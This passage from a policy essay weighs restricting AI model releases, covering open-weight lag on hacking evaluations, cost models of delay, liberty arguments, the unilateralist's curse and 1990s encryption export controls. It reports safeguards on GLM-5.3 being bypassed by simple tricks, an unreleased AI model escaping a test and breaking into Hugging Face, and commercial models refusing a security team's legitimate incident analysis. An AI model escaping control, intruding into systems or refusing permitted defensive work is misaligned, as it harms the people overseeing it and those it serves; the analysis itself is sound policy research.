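| General ability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | January–September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Hacking (Barry) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

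The general lag seems to have grown slightly while AISI's hacking lag shrank, so there is no clear trend.

The differences arise partly because open-weight models are further behind at some tasks than at others. Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models on general tests in July 2026. But when NIST, the US standards institute, tested whether it could exploit software flaws to run arbitrary code on a target, it failed on all 41 attempts, while the most capable models succeeded on about 20. This gap is consistent with the suggestion in The Decoder that distillation did not pass on Claude's hacking skills.

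The delay also depends on the length of the task. On 70 short hacking tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the longer test weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks. AISI also could not tell whether a model that got stuck lacked hacking skill or had lost track of a long task.

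The measured gap between the same open and closed models can depend on the test. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one set of tests for models of every period, because each test reflects the period in which it was made. On an old test, both open and closed models may score close to 100%, so the gap seems to have vanished. On a very new one, only the latest closed models may score well. Developers can also train their models for well-known public tests, but not for questions they have never seen. That would make open models look further behind on private tests, and possibly on an unusual one like furniture assembly.

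The measured delay also depends on which events mark its start and end. A closed model exists inside the company before its release, so a lag measured from release is shorter than the true one. For Kimi K3, the end could be July 16, 2026, when Moonshot let people use the model on its servers, or eleven days later, when it published the weights. Moonshot recommends at least 64 high-end chips to run the model, so most people could not easily run it even with the weights. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip, the kind sold for gaming, match the best models of any given date within a year. That may be a better measure of when a capability reaches private individuals, though anyone willing to rent chips can use it sooner.

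None of these figures measures the effect of a restriction. Followers would trail the leaders somewhat even if governments did nothing, because copying takes time. Measuring the delay a policy adds would require knowing what the lag would have been without it, which nobody can observe. The hacking estimates also don't cover biology, where the case for delay is strongest.

In July, AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would reproduce the recent leap in hacking by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. By September, there were signs that they would. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported for Anthropic that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, an ability the company had announced in Mythos Preview five months earlier. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their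 simulated tests but failed against protected Claude models. Anthropic competes with GLM's developer, so it had an interest in this finding, but AISI soon found something similar in another open-weight model.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5

AISI's December 2026 comparison of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best available test of how long a capability stays restricted. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November.

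*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes how AISI compared the two models. Both ran in the same software with the same standard hacking tools, on simulated networks with no internet connection. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards to measure ability rather than willingness. It tested Kimi as Moonshot offers it, and Kimi refused no requests.

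The three networks had stronger protection than those in AISI's earlier tests. In Doing Life, a small company network, every machine had antivirus software and weaker login methods did not work. The model started inside the network and had to complete 23 steps. In Doing Life Advanced, it started outside without a password, and the only way in was a vulnerable website that AISI had deliberately put there. The machines also had up-to-date software, and their accounts had fewer permissions. In Zero Energy, the hardest of the three, AISI planted no route through the network, and a security review had found none.

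| Network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 of 10 attempts succeeded; on average reached step 20 of 23 | 2 of 10 succeeded; on average reached step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 succeeded | None of 10 succeeded; the best reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy | None of 12 succeeded | None of 12 succeeded |

Each of Kimi's successful attempts cost about $42, but an attacker would also have to pay for the failed attempts, which were the majority. If a failure costs as much as a success, an attacker would spend about $140 per success on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version. Both amounts are far less than a skilled human attacker's salary or a typical ransom. AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5.

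The results do not show that Kimi could break into a well-run company. The tests had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and the networks did not include the cloud services that many companies now use. AISI also did not test other skills, such as writing new exploits.

Both models failed to break into a network without known weaknesses, but that protection may not last long. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two closed OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, broke into Zero Energy on every completed attempt. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, one could do the same by the middle of 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which Martin cites, also expects open models to match the best current closed models during 2027.

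The delay was about five months for the capability that Mythos 5 had in June. Moonshot would have needed part of that time to build its model even if Americans had not restricted theirs.

### When enforcement becomes too expensive

A restriction can also fail gradually, as more actors become able to get around it. Sytsma's framework describes this by treating the spread of a capability as an economic decision, in which each actor compares what the capability is worth to them with what it costs to acquire. As the cost falls, acquiring it becomes worthwhile for more actors. The authorities will tolerate only some of them, so they have to stop a growing number of others, which may eventually take more work than they can sustain.

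Suppose, using invented figures, that ten untrusted actors can afford a capability today, that its cost halves every six months, and that each halving doubles the number who can afford it. An agency able to watch 100 of them would reach its limit in about 20 months. A control that multiplied the cost by eight would delay that by 18 months, while doubling the agency's capacity would delay it by only six months.

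Sytsma therefore recommends enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises. An automatic check that a few large cloud companies apply to all their customers might qualify, because each additional customer adds little work, but investigating people one by one would not.

Sytsma concludes that such a regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. Costs must keep falling, many actors must want the capability once it is cheap, and enforcement must fail to keep pace with them. A government can do little about progress in other countries, but it can make acquisition harder and enforcement more efficient.

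The framework is deliberately simple and does not predict when any real control will fail. Its most useful lesson for officials is that a control can weaken even when the policy stays the same, so a rule that worked last year may need tightening to have the same effect this year. Sytsma expects export controls and similar tools to provide only temporary protection.

### Whom a delay slows

A company that withholds its own model does not stop its rivals from building theirs. They keep their own chips and staff, so k stays at 1 for them in the delay formula.

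Withholding a model may slow rivals who depend on distillation, because they need its outputs to train their own models. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. If that is true, wider access to Fable helped a competitor catch up. Withholding Fable would then have made Moonshot's work harder, but might not have stopped it.

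Restricting a model causes the longest delay for would-be users with the fewest alternatives. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model with three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, may be able to steal weights, distil a model, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign substitute. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders include many small organisations and volunteers, who may have neither the money nor the legal freedom to look for substitutes.

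Commey assumes that under a restriction, each sophisticated adversary and each defender has a constant chance per year of finding an adequate substitute. If a group's yearly rate is λ, its members wait 1/λ years on average, and each member's chance of still having no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). An immediate public release would raise a member's chance of having the capability at that date by the same amount. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 13 and 17 months.

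| Group | Chance of having a substitute after one year of restriction | What immediate release would add |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 39 percentage points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 percentage points |
| Opportunistic attackers | close to 0% | close to 100 percentage points |

So the restriction gives the most dangerous attackers an advantage over the defenders, which is the opposite of its purpose, but it also holds back nearly all the opportunists. The table therefore supports both sides of the debate. Which effect matters more depends on how much harm each group would do and how much the defenders would prevent. The table is based on the assumption that the model is equally useful to everyone. If it is much more useful for attack than for defence, release can help sophisticated adversaries more than defenders, even though those adversaries need it less.

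In a simplified version of the model, Commey shows that open release does more good than controlled access if sophisticated adversaries find substitutes faster than a certain threshold. The threshold falls as defenders become better at turning wide access into protection. If opportunists would do enough harm, or if permanently losing control is bad enough, there is no threshold, and controlled access remains better however quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes.

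Many people favour a compromise in which selected defenders get the model first and the public gets it later. Such a head start works only if the defenders finish putting protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Let μ be the yearly rate at which defenders finish and τ the length of the head start in years. The chance of success is

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

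where λ is the adversaries' rate. With Commey's illustrative figures, defenders take about five months on average, and a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. If defenders take two years on average and adversaries three months, it succeeds only 11% of the time, and an endless head start would do hardly any better. A company that announces a year of exclusive access for defenders has therefore not shown that they will gain anything. It would also need to know how fast they can install repairs.

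Commey then compares four policies: controlled access, a head start for defenders followed by release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few safeguards. With the illustrative figures, the head start does slightly better than open weights with safeguards, and controlled access does much worse than both. Safeguards help even though experts can remove them, because many opportunists won't bother.

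The ranking depends on the inputs. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, open weights with safeguards was best in 44%, the head start in 31%, controlled access in 18% and open weights with few safeguards in 7%. Commey chose the range of each input without data, so these percentages are not probabilities. A wider range raised controlled access to 32%, almost level with open weights with safeguards. The result was more sensitive to opportunistic misuse than to how fast adversaries found substitutes. Controlled access was best in about 3% of cases in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38% in the highest.

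The model helps identify what governments would have to measure, but it would be wrong to cite it as evidence that openness is usually better. The measurements include how long adversaries and defenders each need to find a substitute and how many new attackers a release would create. Commey stresses that the lag between AI model releases is not the same as any of these. A state may steal an AI model long before an open equivalent appears, and a hospital may take a year to start using one it could download today.

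In at least one real case, filters on commercial AI models slowed a defender during an emergency. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The company's security team wanted AI to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they ran on their own machines. The intruder was an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a test with reduced safeguards, so the incident doesn't show that public access would have made anyone safer.

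Commey advises against treating a company's preference about whether a model should be open as a guide to what is best for society, because developers have money at stake in that choice.

If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, restricting another copy does not slow that state. The restriction can then be worthwhile only if it prevents enough harm from less capable attackers to outweigh the protection that defenders lose.

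## Whether people may be restricted because others would misuse a tool

Nearly everyone who wants to use a restricted AI model has no wish to hurt anyone. A restriction that delays attackers by five months also costs honest people five months of use, so a government needs to explain why it may limit what they do because of what a few strangers might do. The usual argument has four premises and a conclusion:

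1. The state may prevent people from doing grave harm to others.
2. Some users of this tool will do grave harm with it.
3. Nobody can pick out those users in advance.
4. No milder measure would prevent the harm.
5. Therefore the state may restrict everyone's use of the tool.

### Testing the premises

Even defenders of liberty accept the first premise. In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may interfere with someone's conduct only if it damages, or is likely to damage, others. He added that such damage does not always justify interference. For instance, someone who does best in a competitive examination harms the other candidates, but society is better off allowing the competition.

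Mill also thought that governments may act before a crime happens. He considered this power easier to abuse than the power to punish, because officials can plausibly describe almost any freedom as a help to some criminal. One of his examples was poison. If people bought it only to commit murder, a government could rightly ban it, but they also need it for useful purposes. Mill thought restrictions on such goods infringe the liberty of the buyer, not the seller. If he was right, a hospital or programmer who wanted to use a restricted AI model has a stronger complaint than the company that wanted to release it.

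The second premise is a prediction, and the evidence for it varies. Criminals already use AI, but there is no known case of anyone using it to start a pandemic. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) connects cases like this to the precautionary principle, which holds that a serious enough potential harm can justify action before anyone is sure it will happen. The article also warns that too much precaution would stifle research, and recommends stronger measures only for greater risks.

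Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022), in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, accept that a government may sometimes censor science. If a laboratory found an easy way to make a virus as deadly and contagious as smallpox, they think the state could limit the details to people who need them for protective work. But they point out that authoritarian governments habitually defend censorship by calling speech dangerous. If nobody checks an agency's judgment of the danger, it could justify almost anything. A government that cites such a danger should therefore have to show its evidence to someone who can overrule it, such as a court, even if the details are too sensitive to publish.

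To test the third premise, imagine a tool with a billion users, 100 of whom are malicious. Even a screening method that caught 99% of the malicious users and wrongly flagged only 1% of the honest ones would flag about 10 million honest users along with 99 malicious ones. Anyone it flagged would almost certainly be innocent.

It would be unfair to punish people on that evidence. But a developer could withhold the tool's most dangerous functions from the people the screening flagged, or ask them for more information, without affecting the other 990 million. The third premise is too strong for a closed model, because even crude screening can spare most honest users from restrictions. It is much closer to true for an open-weight model, because anyone can download a copy without identifying themselves.

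The fourth premise also depends on whether the developer keeps the weights. Mill suggested a register of poison sales instead of a ban. The seller would record the buyer's name and address, the quantity, and the stated purpose, which would barely inconvenience an honest buyer but would leave evidence against a murderer. The nearest equivalent for a closed model is an account with a verified identity and a record of use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that developers monitor for misuse and limit dangerous capabilities to vetted users, but acknowledges that someone who has the weights may be able to get around many such measures.

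Another milder measure is to punish attackers afterwards. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers whether governments could rely on this, since most malicious uses of AI are already illegal. It warns that developers would then have little or no duty to prevent harm, and that the police might face a flood of new kinds of crime. Punishment also does little to deter attackers who expect to die or never to be identified.

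Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. The restriction also has to work, and it may not if attackers can download an equivalent model from another country. It must also prevent enough harm to justify the burden on everyone else.

### How much harm justifies a burden on everyone

Suppose the only way to stop the 100 malicious users is to withdraw the tool from all one billion users. Whether that is justified depends on what the 100 could do with it. The table compares three invented cases, assuming a world population of 8 billion.

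| What each malicious user could do | Chance that at least one succeeds | Average number of deaths | Average risk of death per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill one person, with certain success | 100% | 100 | 1 in 80 million |
| Kill 10 million people, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success | 0.1% | 10,000 | 1 in 800,000 |
| Kill 10 million people, with a 1 in 100 chance of success | 63% | 10 million | 1 in 800 |

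Honest users could also be victims of misuse, which partly answers the complaint that the state is sacrificing them for other people. In the third case, almost all of them would give up the tool to avoid a 1 in 800 chance of death, so a government could justify the restriction to each of them as being in their own interest. In the first case, most would rather keep the tool, since they accept much greater risks when they travel by car. Withdrawing every tool that had contributed to 100 deaths would also leave society with few tools.

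The second case is the hardest. Most likely nobody would die, but the expected number of deaths is 10,000, the same as if a disaster were certain to kill 10,000 people. A patient whose treatment depends on the tool might gladly accept a risk of 1 in 800,000. But seven in eight people in this example don't use the tool. They would face the same risk with much less to gain, and the users cannot accept it on their behalf.

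The second and third cases differ only in each attacker's chance of success, which is very hard to estimate. In a chapter of *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, the philosopher Thomas Douglas describes two biases that affect such estimates. People may exaggerate the likelihood of events like those they have recently experienced, and may underestimate how bad a harm is when it affects many people. An official might therefore be too strict in the year after a pandemic and too relaxed 20 years later. Douglas suggests that a committee of scientific, health and security experts might find this work less burdensome than individual scientists would.

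### Misuse as a cost of liberty

In *Technology, liberty, and guardrails* (2024), Kevin Mills, a philosopher then at MIT, defends users' freedom against a different kind of authority, the developers who build safeguards into their own products. He argues that these safeguards are justified only if they prevent accidental misuse or are a proportionate way to stop people from using the technology to violate others' rights. In his view, a company that blocks whatever it disapproves of does not properly respect its users' freedom. Mills concludes that preserving liberty may require people to get used to technologies that some users will inevitably misuse.

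Tang Institute's *Moral Guardrails in ChatGPT*, a report of a talk by Mills, describes how ChatGPT refused to write a story in which a COVID vaccine caused major health problems and refused to help make an explosive device. Mills's second reason covers the refusal to help make a bomb, because a bomb threatens the right to life. It is harder to see whose rights the story would violate, although someone might argue that readers could mistake it for fact and come to harm by accident.

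Mills's position holds even if one user could kill millions, because mass murder violates rights. His principle permits safeguards against it, and his talk left open that developers may sometimes be morally required to install them. But the idea that some misuse comes with liberty does very little to resolve such a case. The victims would suffer most of the harm, and nearly all the disagreement would be about which safeguards are proportionate. For example, Claude refused to answer Joshua Quick's question about clinical samples. The filter's aim was legitimate, but it blocked an honest scientist.

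A government that bans a model needs at least as good a reason as a company that limits one. Someone who dislikes one company's refusals can try another company's model, but a ban may leave no legal alternative.

### Extraordinary interventions

The journalist Derek Thompson has argued that AI is not a normal technology because it develops dangerous abilities that even its makers do not foresee. In his view this justifies extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, reply that such action has serious costs of its own. (Sayash Kapoor also worked on the framework for marginal risk.) They describe three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

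- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of harm that officials expect rather than harm that has occurred.
- It limits the liberty of people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration or executive order.

The more of these three marks an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from Claude Mythos 5 had at least the second and third. Most of the people it affected had no plans to attack anyone, and the order came from the executive branch rather than from a new law.

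Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes justified, but consider it a more extraordinary step when a government could reduce the danger in a less restrictive way, such as by helping hospitals secure their computers or screening orders for synthetic DNA. A supporter of restriction can reply that defences nobody has built yet will not protect anyone this year, which is a fair reason for a temporary restriction. But a government that never built the defences could use the same argument to extend the restriction indefinitely, so it should have to show progress on them each time it seeks an extension.

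The second mark applies to many rules that people accept. Airport security staff search millions of passengers who have no intention of hijacking a plane, and pharmacists require prescriptions from patients who would never abuse a drug. The mark shows that a rule restricts liberty, but not that it does so too much. An AI company may also bear some responsibility for what people do with a model it chose to publish.

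The third mark is a criticism of how a government acts, and a legislature could answer it by passing the same restriction as an ordinary law. But if other developers catch up within four to seven months, a capability may be public before a bill reaches a vote. A legislature could avoid this delay by deciding in advance what evidence would allow officials to act, how long an order could last, and who would hear appeals.

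Kapoor and Narayanan also worry that one restriction will lead to another. To enforce the first, a government might need to license every new model, ban open weights, or even limit the movement of researchers between countries. They ask supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop. One of their own examples suggests that ordinary lawmaking can set such a limit. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill to make it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who had knowingly aided a crime.

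### The developer's responsibility

A developer may be wrong to publish a model even if a government would be wrong to stop it. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, similarly distinguishes the view that the state should leave scientists free to choose their research from scientific isolationism, his term for the view that scientists need not consider how people will use their results. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, came close to scientific isolationism when he said that scientists go ahead with whatever is "technically sweet" and argue about what to do with it afterwards.

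Douglas thinks there is a presumption against isolationism, because few people accept it outside science. Someone who sells household chemicals that criminals can turn into illegal drugs ought to consider that possibility, even though most customers only want to clean their kitchens. He allows that sellers may have a weaker duty because they do not intend the misuse and are not directly responsible for it, but they still have one.

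One reason to treat developers more leniently than attackers is that enabling harm differs from causing it. Someone who releases a virus causes the deaths that follow, while a developer whose model helped make the virus only enabled the attacker, who was free to stop at any point. Enabling can still be seriously wrong, depending on what the enabler knows. A shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife to a stranger has done nothing wrong, but shares the blame if the customer has just threatened to kill someone. A developer that publishes weights is somewhere between the two, because it cannot identify a particular attacker but can be almost certain that some of its many users are malicious.

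It also matters whether the enabler gives someone reasons to act or the means to do what they already wanted. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression"* attribute this distinction to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Persuading someone that a robbery is worthwhile gives them a reason, while driving the getaway car gives them the means. The line may be unclear, according to the notes, since telling a robber which bank has poor security could count as either. Detailed technical help from a model is more like driving the getaway car, because an attacker who asks for it has usually already decided what to do.

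Another reason for leniency is that the developer foresees the harm but does not intend it. Under the doctrine of double effect, a traditional principle, people may sometimes cause a harm they foresee if they do not intend it as a goal or as a means to one, and if the benefit is great enough. For example, a doctor may give a dying patient strong painkillers that could shorten the patient's life, but may not give them in order to kill. A typical open-weight developer meets the first condition, because hospitals and researchers can benefit from the model without anyone carrying out an attack. This distinguishes the developer from an accomplice, but to justify the release it must still show that the benefits are great enough.

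A developer should at least find out what its model can do before publishing it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes two ways to argue that a release is safe. The developer can show either that the model cannot help with severe harm or that safeguards will stop people from using it that way. Developers of open-weight models can seldom rely on safeguards, so they need better evidence about what the model can do.

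### The defence that someone else would have published

Releasing a model does no additional harm if withholding it would achieve nothing. Developers often say this is the case because a rival will soon publish something equivalent, but that is usually only partly true.

Suppose a model would enable two serious attacks a month for three years, or 72 in total. If a rival is certain to publish an equivalent after five months, publishing now adds ten attacks. If there is only an 80% chance that the rival will publish, the expected number of added attacks rises to about 22 (80% of 10 plus 20% of 72). Most of those 22 come from the one-in-five chance that the rival never publishes. A developer that is fairly sure a rival will publish may therefore still be responsible for a lot of harm.

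Such predictions can be badly wrong. In 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms might produce an enormous explosion, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb.

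A developer that predicts its competitors will publish powerful models can also make that prediction come true. If it publishes first, its competitors may feel they have to publish theirs to keep their customers. Each company can then truthfully say that the others would have gone ahead, although all of them might have waited if they could have agreed to. Governments could help by setting a common rule, at least for the companies they can regulate.

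For some acts, it is no defence that someone else would have done the same, even if that is certain. A contract killer cannot excuse a murder by saying that the client would have hired someone else, because taking part in a murder is wrong whether or not it would have happened anyway. The same is true of helping a known terrorist build a weapon. But the main objection to publishing a general-purpose model is that it adds to the danger, so how much it adds matters. The defence is therefore reasonable for a developer whose model is no more dangerous than those already available, but weak for one whose model would be the first of its kind.

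### When any one developer can decide for everyone

Even if every developer wants only to do good, harmful releases can happen too often. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each relies on their own judgement, one overoptimistic person is enough for the step to go ahead. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin, who thought that a few could do little harm, imported a dozen or two from England. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

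Suppose that N developers each have a model whose release would do more harm than good, and that each has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe. Each developer holds back with probability 1 − p, so all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one releases its model is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each developer independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of ten is wrong is about 40%. With 50 developers, it is about 92%.

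The formula can also test the defence that someone else would have published a harmful model anyway. With ten developers, the chance that at least one of the other nine will release such a model is about 37%, so the defence will usually be wrong. With 50 developers, it will usually be right. Having more independent developers therefore makes both the defence more likely to be true and a harmful release more likely.

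These figures depend on the developers' mistakes being independent, but developers read the same research and may use the same tests. If all ten rely entirely on a single test that has a 5% chance of missing the danger, the chance of a harmful release is only 5%, but when the test fails, all ten release their models. The figures also depend on every developer trying to do what is best for everyone. Commercial pressure would probably make p larger.

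Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this situation become less willing to act alone. Developers can share evidence before deciding, or each can imagine that its estimate of the benefits is the highest in the group and ask whether it would still go ahead. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest a majority vote. In the example with ten developers, at least six would have to be wrong for a majority to approve the harmful release. That would happen about once in 360,000 cases if their mistakes were independent, but once in 20 if all ten relied on the same faulty test.

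Requiring everyone to agree would create the opposite problem. If ten developers or officials each had a veto and a 5% chance of wrongly judging a beneficial model dangerous, they would block about 40% of beneficial releases. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

Many people also admire those who acted alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most colleagues with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, argues that acting alone has usually done good. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that a vote could include people who cannot act themselves, and the wider public might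 well have sided with Ellsberg. This is a good reason not to leave the decision about AI models to developers alone.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, agrees with the theory but thinks that existing institutions often limit the damage. A chemist who is too hopeful about a new malaria drug should still pass it on for further testing, because later trials exist to find side effects. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he gives future AI as an example of all three. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no one can reject the model at a later stage. A law requiring independent tests before publication would create a stage at which it could be rejected.

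But a national law would bind only developers in one country. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same problem can arise between governments, since the country with the most favourable view of a project is most likely to allow it. If that country lets a developer publish a model's weights, people everywhere else can download them.

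## Encryption controls, and whether publishing a model is speech

A country cannot use its laws to recall a file that has already gone abroad. The US government ran into this problem in the 1990s, when it tried to keep strong encryption away from foreigners. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The government classed it as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles, so people generally needed a licence to send encryption software abroad. Officials feared that terrorists and drug smugglers would use encryption to hide their plans, and that American spies would be unable to read foreign messages.

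Encryption controls are the closest precedent for controls on AI weights, because encryption software is also dual use and easy to copy. They also led to the court rulings that lawyers now cite when arguing over whether publishing a model is speech.

### Weak keys, PGP and the Clipper chip

An encryption key is a number, and each extra bit of length doubles how many keys an attacker may have to try. From 1992, American companies could easily get permission to export mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion keys. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez showed that this was too few when he found the 40-bit key for a test message from the Netscape browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. Netscape's American version used 128-bit keys, and the same equipment could not have tried them all in the lifetime of the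 universe.

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email and files. Other people put it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. In 1993 federal investigators began investigating whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him, and the investigation did nothing about the copies that people already had.

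The Clinton administration tried a different approach in 1993 with the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly but let the police listen in. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. With every call, the phone would send a block of data containing an encrypted copy of the key for that call. Police with legal authority could get both halves of the chip's key, use them to recover the call's key, and decrypt the call.

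In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way around this. The receiving chip checked that the block was genuine using a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could keep trying fake blocks until one passed, and then make encrypted calls that the police could not unlock. Hardly anyone bought the phones anyway. Foreign customers had no reason to want a phone that the US government could tap, and the government gave up on the chip within a few years.

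The controls also treated the same code differently on paper and on disk. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* but not of a disk containing the same code. Protesters wore shirts printed with a working encryption program only a few lines long. In 1997 PGP's makers printed its code in a set of books and sent them to Europe, where volunteers scanned more than 6,000 pages and rebuilt the software. Exporting the books was legal because the rules exempted printed material, although the government reserved the right to restrict pages that were easy to scan.

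The government loosened its export controls on encryption in stages. At the end of 1996 it began to let companies export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop ways for the police to recover the keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. In January 2000 the government let companies export most consumer products with keys of any length after a single review. People could publish source code online if they notified the government, though sales to a few hostile countries remained illegal.

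### What the controls achieved and what they cost

The main benefit of the controls would have been foreign messages that American spies could read. There were probably some, but there is no public record of how many. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, and for years the software that American companies sold abroad came with weak keys. But anyone who wanted strong encryption badly enough could download PGP. The controls therefore delayed careless users for several years but hardly delayed determined ones, much as Commey's model predicts for restrictions on AI.

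*Encryption's Bounty*, an essay on the court battles, describes how American companies lost foreign customers to products from France and elsewhere. Some American companies then developed encryption abroad and imported it, which was legal. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries.

The controls also made people cautious about what they said and taught. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, covered encryption in a course on computers and the law. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, he worried that he might have to keep foreign students out of the class. Software companies told the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, that they had good reason not to criticise the rules in public because they depended on the officials who issued licences.

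The most lasting harm came from the weak encryption itself. When a browser connects to a website, the two agree on an encryption method that both support. American websites had to support the weak "export-grade" methods so that foreign browsers could connect, and many never removed them after 2000. In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK, which let an attacker who could intercept a connection trick many browsers and websites into using a weak 512-bit key, of a type that has to be much longer than other types to be equally secure. Breaking one took several hours and about $100 of rented computing. More than a third of web servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable.

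Two months later, researchers announced a related flaw called Logjam, which affected about 8% of the million most popular websites. Many of these sites relied on the same large prime number. After about a week of calculations on that number, an attacker could break each connection that used it in a minute or two. Both flaws endangered Americans, whose encryption the government had never meant to weaken, and both became public 15 years after the export limits had mostly ended.

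### Code that expresses ideas and does things

Two academics challenged the export rules under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which stops the government from "abridging the freedom of speech". One of them, Daniel Bernstein, had written an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He wanted to publish a paper about it together with its source code, the form of a program that people write and read. A program called a compiler must translate source code into object code, a string of ones and zeros, before a computer can run it. The State Department told Bernstein that he needed a licence for both the code and the paper.

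In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that source code was different from a recipe or a manual because it could control a computer directly. Fletcher replied that people can read source code, and that a computer cannot run it until it is translated. More importantly, she wrote, speech does not lose its protection because it has a practical function. She pointed out that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not let the government license what people say. Her example is more persuasive now that people operate AI models by typing ordinary sentences.

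Fletcher treated the licence requirement as a prior restraint, a rule that blocks publication in advance rather than punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that such rules are unconstitutional. This one gave officials almost unlimited discretion and applicants very little protection against its misuse. But she emphasised that the ruling was narrow and that much software expresses nothing. She was also more troubled by attempts to stop the flow of scientific ideas than the flow of encryption products.

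The other two judges were less sure that code was speech. Judge Nelson dissented because he thought encryption source code was mainly a tool for operating computers. Judge Bright joined Fletcher but saw merit in Nelson's view, and suggested the Supreme Court might need to decide.

Fletcher's opinion no longer has legal force. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it in September 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before they did, and they never ruled on the question. Other courts still cite Fletcher's reasoning.

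The second academic, Junger, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. Officials told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but might need one for the same chapter in electronic form. The trial judge ruled against him. According to Internet Library's summary, the judge found that people nearly always export encryption software "to transfer functions, not to communicate ideas".

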